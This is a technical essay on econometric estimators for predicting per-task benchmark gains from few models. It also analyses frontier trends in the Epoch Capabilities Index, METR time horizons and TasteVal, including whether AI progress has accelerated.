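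The size of successive gains is harder to study directly because even the longest-running benchmarks have seen only around a dozen improvements, according to Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. Epoch AI therefore studied world records for completing video games quickly, and found in 25 categories that improvements shrink in a regular pattern as records accumulate. But a record can only get better, so these data don't show the reversals that noise causes in ordinary task scores.

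Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* comes closest to addressing the question in the 2022 post's title. It fits S-shaped curves to total scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-bench, and tests them on larger models left out of the fit. Across a tenfold increase in scale, the predictions were off by an average of 6 points. They worked only once scores had begun to improve, because a steep rise is hard to predict from models that still score poorly, as the small Gopher models did on MMLU.

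## Estimators for many tasks and few models

With three models, a forecaster can correct Nickell bias by doubling the estimated slope and adding 1, if scores follow an autoregression with task effects and contain little run noise. Econometricians have developed other estimators for panels with many units and few periods, and most of these can use more than three models. All start from the autoregression $y_{i,t} = a_i + \rho\, y_{i,t-1} + e_{i,t}$ but differ in how they handle the task effect $a_i$. Subtracting each model's average score from its task scores before estimation removes the progress that all tasks share.

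### Least squares with and without task effects

The simplest option ignores the task effects and fits one line through all the pairs of scores. The estimate from this plain least squares is too high, because a task that is easy for one model is usually easy for the next, and the regression counts this lasting difference as persistence. Let $L$ be the variance of the tasks' long-run levels and $\gamma$ the variance of a task's scores around its own level. With many tasks, the estimate approaches

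$$\rho + (1-\rho)\frac{L}{L+\gamma}$$

Plain least squares is therefore reliable only if all tasks have nearly the same long-run level.

Adding a constant for every task removes the lasting differences between tasks but introduces Nickell bias, which makes the persistence estimate too low, so the method needs a long series. If run noise is negligible and there are many tasks, the true persistence lies between the estimates with and without these constants. Comparing them is an easy first check, though with few models the gap is often too wide to be useful.

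### An earlier score as an instrument

Anderson and Hsiao proposed a different approach in the early 1980s. They subtract each task's previous equation from its current one, which eliminates the task effect. For three models with gains $g_1$ and $g_2$, this leaves

$$g_2 = \rho\, g_1 + e_2 - e_1$$

OLS still fails, because the first gain contains $e_1$ and the error contains $-e_1$. Anderson and Hsiao therefore use an instrument, a variable that is related to the predictor but not to the error. The first model's score, $y_0$, can serve as one because it precedes both innovations. The estimate is a ratio of two covariances across tasks:

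$$\hat\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y_0, g_2)}{\mathrm{Cov}(y_0, g_1)}$$

Suppose the first model scores 10 points above a task's long-run level and the persistence is 0.5. On average, the score falls by 5 points at the next model and by another 2.5 at the one after. Dividing the second drop by the first gives the persistence, 0.5.

The method assumes that innovations are uncorrelated over time, so a surprise on one model does not predict a surprise on the next. It also needs each task's scores to return towards that task's level. When ρ is close to 1 they hardly do, so both covariances are close to zero and their ratio is mostly noise. Econometricians call this a weak instrument. The instrument is also weak when tasks differ widely in level, because most of the variation in first scores is then unrelated to later gains.

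The next table shows both problems. I calculated the values for a series that starts from its long-run distribution. The table compares tasks whose levels have the same standard deviation as one innovation with tasks whose levels vary four times as much.

| True ρ | Plain least squares, similar levels | Plain least squares, different levels | Correlation of instrument and gain, similar levels | Correlation of instrument and gain, different levels |
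|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.94 | −0.50 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.96 | −0.38 | −0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.97 | −0.27 | −0.12 |

The wider spread is probably more realistic for benchmarks. It would describe tasks whose levels have a standard deviation of 20 points and whose innovations have a standard deviation of 5. With this spread, plain least squares gives an estimate of about 0.95 whatever the true value is. With 60 tasks, the instrument's correlation with the first gain would usually not differ significantly from zero.

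### Using all the earlier scores

With more than three models, several earlier scores can serve as instruments for later gains, and Arellano and Bond's 1991 estimator uses them all. Each instrument supplies a moment condition, which is that the product of the instrument and the error is zero on average. The generalised method of moments (GMM) picks the ρ that brings all the sample averages of these products as close to zero as possible. The number of conditions grows from one with three models to three with four, ten with six and 36 with ten.

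The estimator makes the same assumptions as Anderson and Hsiao's but needs far more tasks than conditions. When there are too many conditions relative to tasks, the instruments start to fit the innovations they should exclude, and the estimate moves back towards the biased least-squares estimate. Judson and Owen (1996), in *Estimating Dynamic Panel Data Models*, simulated 20 units with ten scores each and a persistence of 0.8. Using eight earlier scores instead of two increased the downward bias slightly, from 0.22 to 0.24, and reduced the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.14 to 0.10. A two-step version, which estimates the weights on the conditions from the data, had a downward bias of 0.38 with eight scores.

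Blundell and Bond added a second set of conditions in 1998 to address weak instruments. These keep the original equation in levels and use the previous gain as an instrument for the previous score. When ρ is near 1, scores retain their past gains, so the gain is still informative. But if the series starts from its long-run distribution, the correlation between the first gain and the second score has the same size as the correlation in the table above, with the opposite sign. Wide differences between tasks therefore weaken this instrument too.

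The levels equation still contains the task effect, so the method works only if gains are unrelated to that effect. This holds if a task's initial distance from its long-run level is unrelated to that level. Benchmarks can easily violate this condition. When the first model scores near chance on every task, the tasks with the highest long-run levels start furthest below them and gain the most. If all tasks start at the same score, task effects vary as much as innovations, and the true ρ is 0.5, the levels equation gives an estimate of 1.0.

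### Correcting least squares

In 1995, Kiviet instead kept least squares with task effects, which is biased but fairly precise, and subtracted an estimate of its bias. The bias depends on ρ and the variance of the innovations, so the forecaster first needs rough estimates of both, usually from Anderson and Hsiao's method. The correction assumes that the innovations are unrelated over time and that any additional predictors are strictly exogenous.

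The corrected value can depend on the choice of first estimate. Bruno (2005), in *Estimation and inference in dynamic unbalanced panel data models*, wrote a program for this correction that also accepts panels with missing periods, as when some models lack scores on some tasks. In his example, which uses employment at 29 firms over seven to nine years, least squares with firm effects gives a persistence of 0.41. His most detailed correction raises it to 0.63 if the first estimate comes from Anderson and Hsiao's method and to 0.72 if it comes from Arellano and Bond's. Bruno obtains standard errors by simulating new panels from the corrected equation and repeating the procedure on each.

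A forecaster can avoid the first estimate by inverting Nickell's formula. Carree (2002), in *Nearly Unbiased Estimation in Dynamic Panel Data Models*, found that a straight line approximates the inverse very closely for ρ between 0 and 1. For three models the inverse is exactly $1 + 2\hat\rho$, where $\hat\rho$ is the estimate with task effects. For four it is approximately $0.565 + 1.716\hat\rho$, so an estimate of −0.04 becomes 0.50 after correction.

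Carree's correction also works with few units. In 500 simulated panels of ten units with six usable pairs each and a true persistence of 0.5, the uncorrected estimates averaged 0.22 and the corrected ones 0.50. The correction reduced the root mean squared error from 0.31 to 0.18. Even with five units, the corrected average was 0.48. Unlike the moment estimators, the correction does not depend on how much the units differ in level, because least squares with task effects removes those differences completely. It also assumes that the series has been running long enough to fluctuate around its level, which is doubtful for tasks on which models have only just begun to improve.

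### Run noise invalidates the usual instrument

All of these estimators treat observed scores as true scores. But noise in the first model's score (the instrument) also enters the first gain (the predictor) with the opposite sign, so the two share an error unrelated to persistence.

In the earlier example, a task scored 10 points above its level and then lost 5 points, then 2.5. If all 10 points had been run noise, the task would have lost them at the next model and nothing afterwards, so the estimated persistence would have been 0. If half had been noise, the task would have lost 7.5 points, then 1.25, and the estimate would have been 0.17.

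More generally, let $V$ be the variance of run noise in each score and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the innovations. With three models and many tasks, Anderson and Hsiao's estimate approaches

$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(1+\rho)V}$$

I derived this for a series that starts from its long-run distribution, where the corrected least-squares estimate $1+2\hat\rho$ approaches the same value. With innovations of 5 points and the noise of a 100-question test ($V = 12.5$), both methods give an estimate of 0.46 when the true persistence is 0.9. They differ only when scores are a random walk, which has a true persistence of 1. If the first score is unrelated to later true gains, the corrected least-squares estimate then approaches 0.5 with the same innovations and noise, while Anderson and Hsiao's approaches 0. A forecaster who used Anderson and Hsiao's estimate would wrongly conclude that scores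 do not persist from one model to the next.

With a fourth model, the first score becomes a valid instrument, because the regression of the third gain on the second involves noise from only the last three scores. In Arellano and Bond's method, the forecaster likewise drops the most recent instrument for each gain and keeps the older ones. Blundell and Bond's extra conditions also need a gain from one step earlier.

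The drawback is an even weaker instrument, because only a fraction ρ of the original relationship remains after another model. With task levels that vary by 20 points and the same innovations and noise as before, the correlation between the first score and the second gain is only about −0.05 at ρ = 0.5 and −0.07 at ρ = 0.8. Correlations of that size would need about 1,400 and 800 tasks, respectively, to reach statistical significance, and few benchmarks have that many separate tasks.

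An outside estimate of $V$ is a better remedy with few tasks. The forecaster can remove the noise from the variance and covariance of the gains before applying the correction:

$$\tilde\rho = 1 + 2\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_1,g_2)+V}{\mathrm{Var}(g_1)-2V}$$

If gains have a variance of 58.3 and a covariance of −20.8, ignoring the noise gives a persistence of 0.29. With $V = 12.5$, the formula gives 0.50. The formula is sensitive to $V$ and breaks down when noise makes up most of the variance in gains.

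Splitting each task's questions into two halves helps in part. The forecaster uses the first model's score on one half as the instrument and calculates the gains from the other. Luck on particular questions then no longer affects both the instrument and the gains, but a lucky training run can still raise the scores on both halves.

Education researchers have the same difficulty with pupils' test scores. Andrabi, Das and colleagues (2011), in *Do Value-Added Estimates Add Value?*, applied dynamic panel methods to schools in Pakistan and allowed for both lasting differences between pupils and measurement error. They estimate that only a fifth to a half of learning persists from one grade to the next, and find that ignoring either problem biases the result. The formulas above suggest that the two biases have opposite signs, since lasting differences raise the least-squares estimate of persistence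 and noise lowers it. An estimate that ignores both problems may therefore look plausible only because the errors offset each other.

### Why simulations rank the estimators differently

Judson and Owen compared the estimators on panels of 20 or 100 units with 5 to 30 scores each, usually with 1,000 simulated panels per setting. Each outcome depended on its previous value and one other predictor. The table shows the average error in the estimated persistence for 20 units, with the standard deviation of the estimates in brackets.

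| Estimator | 5 scores, ρ = 0.2 | 5 scores, ρ = 0.8 | 10 scores, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain least squares | 0.21 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.06) | 0.04 (0.04) |
| Least squares with unit effects | −0.15 (0.09) | −0.51 (0.13) | −0.24 (0.07) |
| Kiviet's correction | 0.00 (0.11) | −0.19 (0.16) | −0.05 (0.08) |
| Anderson-Hsiao | 0.02 (0.19) | 0.06 (1.86) | 0.01 (0.22) |
| Arellano-Bond, two earlier scores | −0.06 (0.12) | −0.39 (0.28) | −0.22 (0.14) |

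Judson and Owen recommend Kiviet's correction for panels with up to ten scores and Anderson and Hsiao's simpler method for longer ones. But plain least squares has the smallest total error in both columns with a persistence of 0.8. Buddelmeyer, Jensen and colleagues (2008) report the same exception in *Fixed Effects Bias in Panel Data Estimators*, where the three more elaborate methods generally performed well in simulations but plain least squares outperformed them with 20 units, five periods and a persistence of 0.8.

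Judson and Owen's simulations aren't a good reason to use plain least squares on benchmark tasks. The method tends to give high estimates, so it does well when the true persistence is high. The simulated units also seem to have been quite similar. With 100 units, the bias at ρ = 0.8 was 0.05, which is what the formula for plain least squares gives when the units' levels vary by about as much as one innovation. If tasks varied four times as much, the estimate would be 0.97 instead of 0.85, and it would be almost as high even if the true persistence were zero.

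The size of these differences varies greatly between studies. At a persistence of 0.8, the standard deviation of the levels equals that of the innovations in Bruno's simulations, but is five times as large in Carree's. Large differences make the moment estimators less accurate, so Carree's design favours corrected least squares. His quadratic version of corrected least squares had a lower root mean squared error than Blundell and Bond's published results in all thirty settings he compared.

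The shape of the panel matters as well. Bruno (2004), in *Estimation, inference and Monte Carlo analysis in dynamic panel data models*, simulated 20 units over an average of 20 periods and 10 units over an average of 40. These are the errors at a persistence of 0.8, in panels with slightly uneven lengths and an additional predictor of low persistence:

| Estimator | RMSE, 20 units | RMSE, 10 units |
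|---|---|---|
| Kiviet's correction, most detailed version | 0.049 | 0.040 |
| Least squares with unit effects | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Anderson-Hsiao | 0.126 | 0.104 |
| Arellano-Bond | 0.136 | 0.066 |

Least squares suits panels with few units and many periods, because Nickell bias shrinks as the number of periods grows, while instrumental-variable estimators rely on having many units. Blundell and Bond's estimator overestimated persistence by about 0.05 in Bruno's panels with 20 units, but by 0.20 to 0.29 when the true persistence was 0.2. These results are of little use for a series of six models, because even Bruno's shorter panels averaged 20 periods.

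Rankings also depend on whether a study emphasises bias or total error. Škrabić Perić (2019), in *Do the most frequently used dynamic panel data estimators have the best*, simulated panels with 10 to 30 units and 10 to 30 periods. Kiviet's corrected least squares had the lowest total error (root mean squared error) for persistence throughout, but Blundell and Bond's estimator often had less bias. With 30 units, ten periods and a persistence of 0.8, Kiviet's estimator had a bias of −0.06 and a total error of 0.09, compared with −0.01 and 0.11 for Blundell and Bond's. Total error matters more to a forecaster with one benchmark, so I would choose Kiviet's estimator.

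### Predictors other than the past score

A forecaster may instead want to predict each task's gain from another variable, such as the previous score on a related task. Hjalmarsson shows in *The Stambaugh Bias in Panel Predictive Regressions* that pooling many units does not remove Stambaugh's bias when each unit has its own constant.

Hjalmarsson simulated 10,000 panels of 20 units over 100 periods, using a predictor with a persistence of 0.95 and no true effect. With unit effects, a test at the 5% level falsely detected an effect in 5% of panels when the innovations in predictor and outcome were uncorrelated, 21% at a correlation of −0.4, 55% at −0.7 and 81% at −0.95. The false-positive rate stayed close to 5% for both a bias-corrected version and a regression with one common constant. However, he set every unit's constant to zero, so the common constant would be less reliable for tasks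 that differ in their average gain.

His result also assumes that innovations are independent across units. A predictor that is a property of the model rather than the task, such as training compute or ECI score, has the same value for every task. Sixty tasks then provide only one series of the predictor, so the estimate has the same bias as one from a single regression of the average gain.

### Choosing by the number of models

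The table assumes about 60 tasks. In the formulas, $\hat\rho$ is the least-squares estimate with task effects. The margins are approximate 95% margins for the formulas' estimates when the true persistence is 0.5. For three models I used the usual standard error of a slope, and for the rest I scaled or interpolated Carree's simulation results. The margins ignore run noise and assume that tasks have independent innovations, so they would be too narrow if a shock affected all the mathematics tasks.

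| Models | Little run noise | Margin | Substantial run noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1 + 2\hat\rho$ | ±0.5 | The same formula with $V$ removed, if reruns supply an estimate of $V$; no valid instrument |
| 4 | $0.565 + 1.716\hat\rho$ | ±0.3 | First score as the instrument for the second gain, but 60 tasks are far too few |
| 6 | $0.268 + 1.426\hat\rho$, or Kiviet's correction | ±0.2 | Arellano-Bond without the latest instruments, probably with hundreds of tasks |
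| 10 | $0.121 + 1.221\hat\rho$, or Kiviet's correction | ±0.1 | As for six models, with only a few earlier scores per gain |

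## Trends in the scores of frontier models

The panel estimators need dozens of tasks scored on the same few models. The ECI has the opposite shape, with one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\bigl(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\bigr)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0% to 100%. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The equation contains no dates, so it does not force capability to rise over time.

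### Does one record gain predict the next?

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 models in Epoch AI's table beat every earlier score. The list below orders models by score if they were released on the same day.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.82 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.86 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.57 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.78 | 1.21 |
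| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | 1.22 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.85 | 5.85 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.56 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.74 | 6.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 144.92 | 2.18 |
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 146.53 | 1.61 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.10 | 0.57 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.75 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 1.25 |
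| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.48 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.43 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.75 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.72 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.55 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.85 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.22 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.91 | 1.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.63 | 0.72 |
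| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.29 | 2.66 |

The score for o3-pro comes from an earlier edition of the index, which also sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The 22 gains form 21 consecutive pairs, in which the earlier gain averages 1.56 points and the later one 1.64. The products of the paired deviations from these averages sum to −5.95, and the squared deviations of the earlier gains sum to 52.42. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a slope of the later gain on the earlier one of −0.11, with a standard error of 0.23. Any score for o3-pro between those of o3 and GPT-5 would put the slope between −0.11 and −0.14.

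Kendall's correction moves the slope to −0.08. If gains were unrelated, the average slope would be −1/21, or −0.05, and the estimate is about a quarter of a standard error from that. The bias matters much less here than it did with four pairs. Sampling error is still a problem, because the 95% interval runs from −0.59 to 0.37, which includes both fairly strong alternation and moderate momentum.

### How the choice of records changes the answer

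A series of records can only rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out two weeks after GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 155.07, below the record, so it isn't in the list. In a series that included every model, its low score would lower one gain and raise the next. Records can also arise by luck. Even if all 168 models in the index were equally capable and their scores differed only by chance, about six of them would set a record.

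Small revisions to the scores can change which models count as frontier models. In the earlier edition of the index, GPT-5.2 scored 152.03, below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.99. In the later edition, it scored 0.32 points above Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI treats any increase in the top score as a change of leading model, even when the difference falls within the confidence intervals. The scores may shift again, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a Bayesian version of the index in November 2026.

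The intervals between records vary even more than those between the six OpenAI releases. The first gain took 352 days, while six of the 22 gains were between models released on the same day.

The large gains from the jumps to o1-preview and to o1 account for 76% of the variation in the predictor. o1-preview and o1-mini came out on the same day, and if both are counted, the small difference between them falls between the two large gains. Each large gain then has small neighbours, which pushes the slope down. The two large gains are next to each other if only the day's best model is counted.

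| Series | Pairs | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 record-setters | 21 | −0.11 | 0.23 |
| Without the pairs that contain either large gain | 17 | −0.35 | 0.26 |
| Best model of each day | 15 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Best model of each day, without the pair of large gains | 14 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Record at the end of each quarter | 12 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Record at the end of each quarter, gains since July 2024 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

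None of these slopes differs significantly from zero, but a forecaster who saw only the first row would describe the trend differently from one who saw only the third. The positive slope in the third row comes entirely from one pair of consecutive gains, to o1-mini and then to o1.

The quarterly series suits an autoregression best because its intervals are equal. Its slope is 0.47, or 0.73 after Kendall's correction, but this appearance of strong momentum could come from a shift in the average gain. The frontier did not move in the last three quarters of 2023 and has risen in every quarter since. Such a shift groups small gains at one end of the series and large ones at the other, which raises the estimated slope as persistence would. Among the gains since July 2024, the slope is about zero. Part of the early lull may also be due to missing data, because the November 2023 version of GPT-4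 Turbo has no ECI score.

The gains therefore provide little evidence of momentum from one model to the next. They provide more evidence that the pace of progress changed during 2024, and a regression on calendar date would measure that change better.

### The trend against calendar date

When the predictor is the date, the estimation error in the OLS slope is a weighted sum of the residuals, and the weights depend only on the dates. If each residual averages zero, so does the error, even if the series is short and the residuals are correlated with each other. The slope therefore doesn't have the small-sample bias that affects the autoregression.

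From September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), to the release of GPT-5.5 Pro, the record rose on 12 days. A line fitted to the best model from each of those days rises by 13.6 points a year, with a conventional 95% interval of 12.1 to 15.1. Ho and colleagues estimated the frontier's slope at 0.55 units a year on their original scale (interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about 13 points a year (11 to 16) when converted using the ECI's two fixed points.

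The conventional interval assumes that the residuals are independent, but they may not be, for at least two reasons. A developer often builds several releases on the same base model, so a strong base can keep all of them above the trend line. Measurement errors can also affect neighbouring models together. Ho and colleagues think that their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well yet. That would make the models tested on those benchmarks look more capable than they are.

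If neighbouring residuals resemble each other, each new score adds less information than an independent one would. For a long series of evenly spaced scores with residual persistence ρ, the standard error should be larger than the conventional one by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

At ρ = 0.5 this is 1.73. The rule works well even for short series. An exact calculation for 13 evenly spaced scores (T = 12 pairs) gives 1.69. The slope varies 1.46 times as much as it would with independent residuals. The fitted line also follows the slow swings in the scores, which makes the residuals about 14% too small.

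But the forecaster has to estimate ρ from those same residuals, and this brings the small-sample bias back. The regression has already fitted a constant and a trend, so a true persistence of 0.5 gives an average estimate of

$$0.5-\frac{2+4\times 0.5}{12}\approx 0.17$$

With an estimate of 0.17, the usual adjustment multiplies the standard error by only 1.2. Under the normal approximation, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true slope about 74% of the time without this adjustment and about 82% of the time with it.

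A forecaster could easily miss the problem in the 12 ECI records, because their residuals have an estimated persistence of 0.00. With 11 pairs of consecutive residuals and a fitted trend, the estimate averages zero when the true persistence is about 0.29. At that persistence, the standard error should be 1.3 times as large, which widens the interval to between 11.6 and 15.6 points a year.

Even this interval may be too narrow. If scores follow a random walk with drift, surprises last and scores aren't pulled back to the trend line. The best estimate of the trend is then the total rise divided by the time it took, which is 15.4 points a year, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 22. The estimated persistence of zero doesn't rule this case out. Kiviet and Phillips ran simulations with a fitted trend and ten pairs, one fewer than here. When the true persistence was 0.99, the average estimate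 was only about 0.27, well below what the approximate formula implies, and single estimates varied widely around that average. The 12 scores therefore determine the annual rate to within about 2 points if surprises fade quickly, but only to within about 7 points if they last.

### When developers choose the date

If developers hold a model back until it reaches a target score, a weak training run leads to a later release rather than a low score, so the release date is no longer strictly exogenous.

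Suppose capability rises by β points a year and developers always ship at the planned score, but with random delays. The line through the scores then has a slope of

$$\beta\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{delay})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{date})}\right)$$

The 12 record dates have a standard deviation of 176 days. Delays with a standard deviation of 30 days would lower the slope by about 3%, or 0.4 points a year, and a standard deviation of 60 days would lower it by 12%. The bias shrinks as the series covers more time, so it matters most for claims about the last few months.

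The choice of date can matter more. Epoch AI's table lists o3 as first published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Using the earlier date removes Gemini 2.5 Pro from the list of records, because o3's higher score then comes first. The slope drops from 13.6 to 12.5 points a year, a change of more than one and a half standard errors.

The number of competitors also affects the frontier. If two equally good models have normally distributed scores, the better score is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and with ten such models the best is 1.54 above it. If chance differences between models have a standard deviation of 2 points, going from two serious competitors to ten raises the record by about 2 points, even if the typical model doesn't improve. Spread over a year or two, this increase would be a visible part of the trend. The date is therefore close to strictly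 exogenous for a slope estimated over several years, but less so for a comparison between two short periods.

### Tests for acceleration

Several groups have asked whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI searched for the date at which a bend in the trend best fits the ECI frontier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend shapes on four measures. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results.

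| Scores | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI frontier (Epoch AI) | 17 records, December 2021 to November 2025 | Two joined lines, with the best of 5,000 candidate dates for the bend | 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024, 15.5 after |
| ECI, time horizons, mathematics, WeirdML (Epoch AI) | Models since 2022 or later, starting from fits to 4 or 5 scores | Eight curves, ranked by forecast error up to six months ahead | Acceleration on the first three measures |
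| Time horizons (METR) | 13 records since 2023, of which 11 since 2024 | A line through the logarithm of the horizon | Doubling every 173 days since 2023, every 140 since 2024 |
| Compute multiplier (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 20 models, 8 tasks, 6 runs per task | Separate lines before and after the release of GPT-5.2 | Doubling every 14.0 months before December 2025, every 3.0 after |

The doubling times in the third row come from fitting lines to the horizons Epoch AI lists, which are based on METR's original set of tasks. METR has since revised the tasks, so the comparison between the two periods is more useful than the exact values.

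### The bend in the ECI

Epoch AI estimated 90% intervals by repeatedly drawing models at random from the data, with replacement, and refitting the trend. The intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the first slope, 13 to 18 for the second, 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio between them, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend. In a separate set of 2,000 draws from the frontier points, the bent line scored better than a straight one 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC, two measures of fit that penalise extra parameters.

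In both sets of draws, each model's deviation from the trend is independent of its neighbours'. If several strong releases in a row share a cause, random draws break up the run and understate how often such a run could look like a bend in the trend.

Refitting the two lines to Epoch AI's scores reproduces both slopes and gives residuals with an estimated persistence (ρ) of 0.23. Correcting this estimate for the fitted constant and trend raises it to about 0.5, and correcting for the bend as well would raise it further. If ρ is 0.5, the interval for the speed-up becomes 1.7 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. Its lower end falls from 1.3 to 1.0, so it would just include no acceleration. By a similarly rough calculation, the bent line no longer has the better AIC once ρ exceeds about 0.4.

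The acceleration may still be real. Nearly all of the estimated persistence comes from one pair of neighbours, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which appeared a year apart and both lie more than 5 points above the line. Without that pair's contribution, the persistence is about zero and the original intervals are reasonable. The strength of the statistical case for acceleration depends on whether the residuals are independent, which seventeen scores can't establish.

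The standard alternative is a block bootstrap, which draws blocks of consecutive residuals instead of single ones to preserve the correlation within each block. But 17 records make only about four blocks of four, too few to reproduce the range of histories that could have occurred.

Searching for the best date adds to the uncertainty, because AIC and BIC count the date as one ordinary parameter even though trying 5,000 dates gives many chances to fit random variation. The early scores are also weak evidence. The first four records rose by 14.6 points in 97 days, and the interval for the first of them, Gopher, runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions don't change substantially when it leaves out models from before 2023.

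The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, which makes the bend more convincing. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, while models that don't reason have improved by 6. There is little sign of a second acceleration. The record rose at an average of 14.9 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 15.9 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

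### Comparing trend shapes by their forecasts

Epoch AI compared eight curve shapes, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, without using standard errors. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured how far the predictions were from later models' scores, then added one observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used models up to June 2024.

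Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models performed best on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the comparison cannot establish a specific growth rate.

The ranking doesn't require independent residuals, but its apparent stability partly does. Successive fits share most of their data and predict many of the same models, so a curve that happens to suit one run of strong releases scores well several times for the same success. Epoch AI checked the ranking by dropping one model at a time, which it calls an approximate technique rather than a formal test. When neighbouring models deviate from the trend in the same direction, dropping one leaves the others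 in place, and the ranking looks more stable than it is. For its daily series, Epoch AI instead dropped consecutive blocks of 10% of the data, which guards better against this problem. In one version of the data, it also interpolated between records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in every version.

Separating reasoning models from other models also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 could not have known that this distinction would matter. Epoch AI notes that several changes came within the same few months, including more computation when answering and heavier use of reinforcement learning (training on feedback about whether an answer is right), so the "reasoning" label may reflect any of them.

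The three measures that show acceleration are not independent. They score many of the same models, and Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. All three also lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools. That might mean the acceleration is narrower than it seems, but the WeirdML series covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too short to detect a change reliably.

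### Time horizons and errors that models share

The two METR fits suggest a speed-up, from a doubling every 173 days (conventional 95% interval 152 to 200) to one every 140 days (123 to 163), though the intervals overlap. The later sample is the earlier one without two versions of GPT-4 from 2023, so those two models account for the whole difference. Epoch AI's search dated a 40% acceleration in time horizons to October 2024, six months after the change in trend it found in the ECI.

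The horizons themselves are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimates 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR computes such intervals by resampling tasks, so they show how much the horizon depends on which tasks the test contains, but not how much it would change if the developer trained the model again. Because different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

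An error that affects all recent models at once is a more serious concern for the claim that progress is accelerating. A main author of METR's original study passes on a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion time. If METR's estimates for these tasks are systematically too long or too short, the 2025 trend could be wrong even if every model's score is right.

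From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon rose from 39 to 289 minutes, a doubling every 119 days. If the long tasks take people only two-thirds of the estimated time, and the estimates for the short tasks are correct, the later horizon falls to 193 minutes and the doubling time becomes 149 days, which would remove most of the apparent acceleration. Resampling models or tasks would not reveal this error, because it would be present in every sample. The same author argues that the long-run trend is less affected, because task lengths in the test span a factor of about 10,000, and an error of this size barely changes the slope over that range.

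### A break that depends on the measure

TasteVal shows the largest acceleration. In each run, the model under test proposes experiments, and a fixed second model writes the code and reports the results. The compute multiplier is the amount of computation a human expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the amount the model needs to reach the same score. A model that reaches the expert's score in 20 GPU hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

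Jaffe and Sherburn estimate a doubling time of 3.0 months since December 2025, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0. If correcting for serial correlation made the standard error 1.7 times as large, the upper end would rise to about 7 months, still only half the earlier doubling time of 14 months. So this result doesn't depend on independent residuals in the way that the bend in the ECI does. However, it covers less than a year, and the interval treats the date of the break as known, which makes it too narrow if the date was chosen using the same scores. The error bars on individual models come from resampling tasks and then runs within each task, so they also leave out chance differences between training runs.

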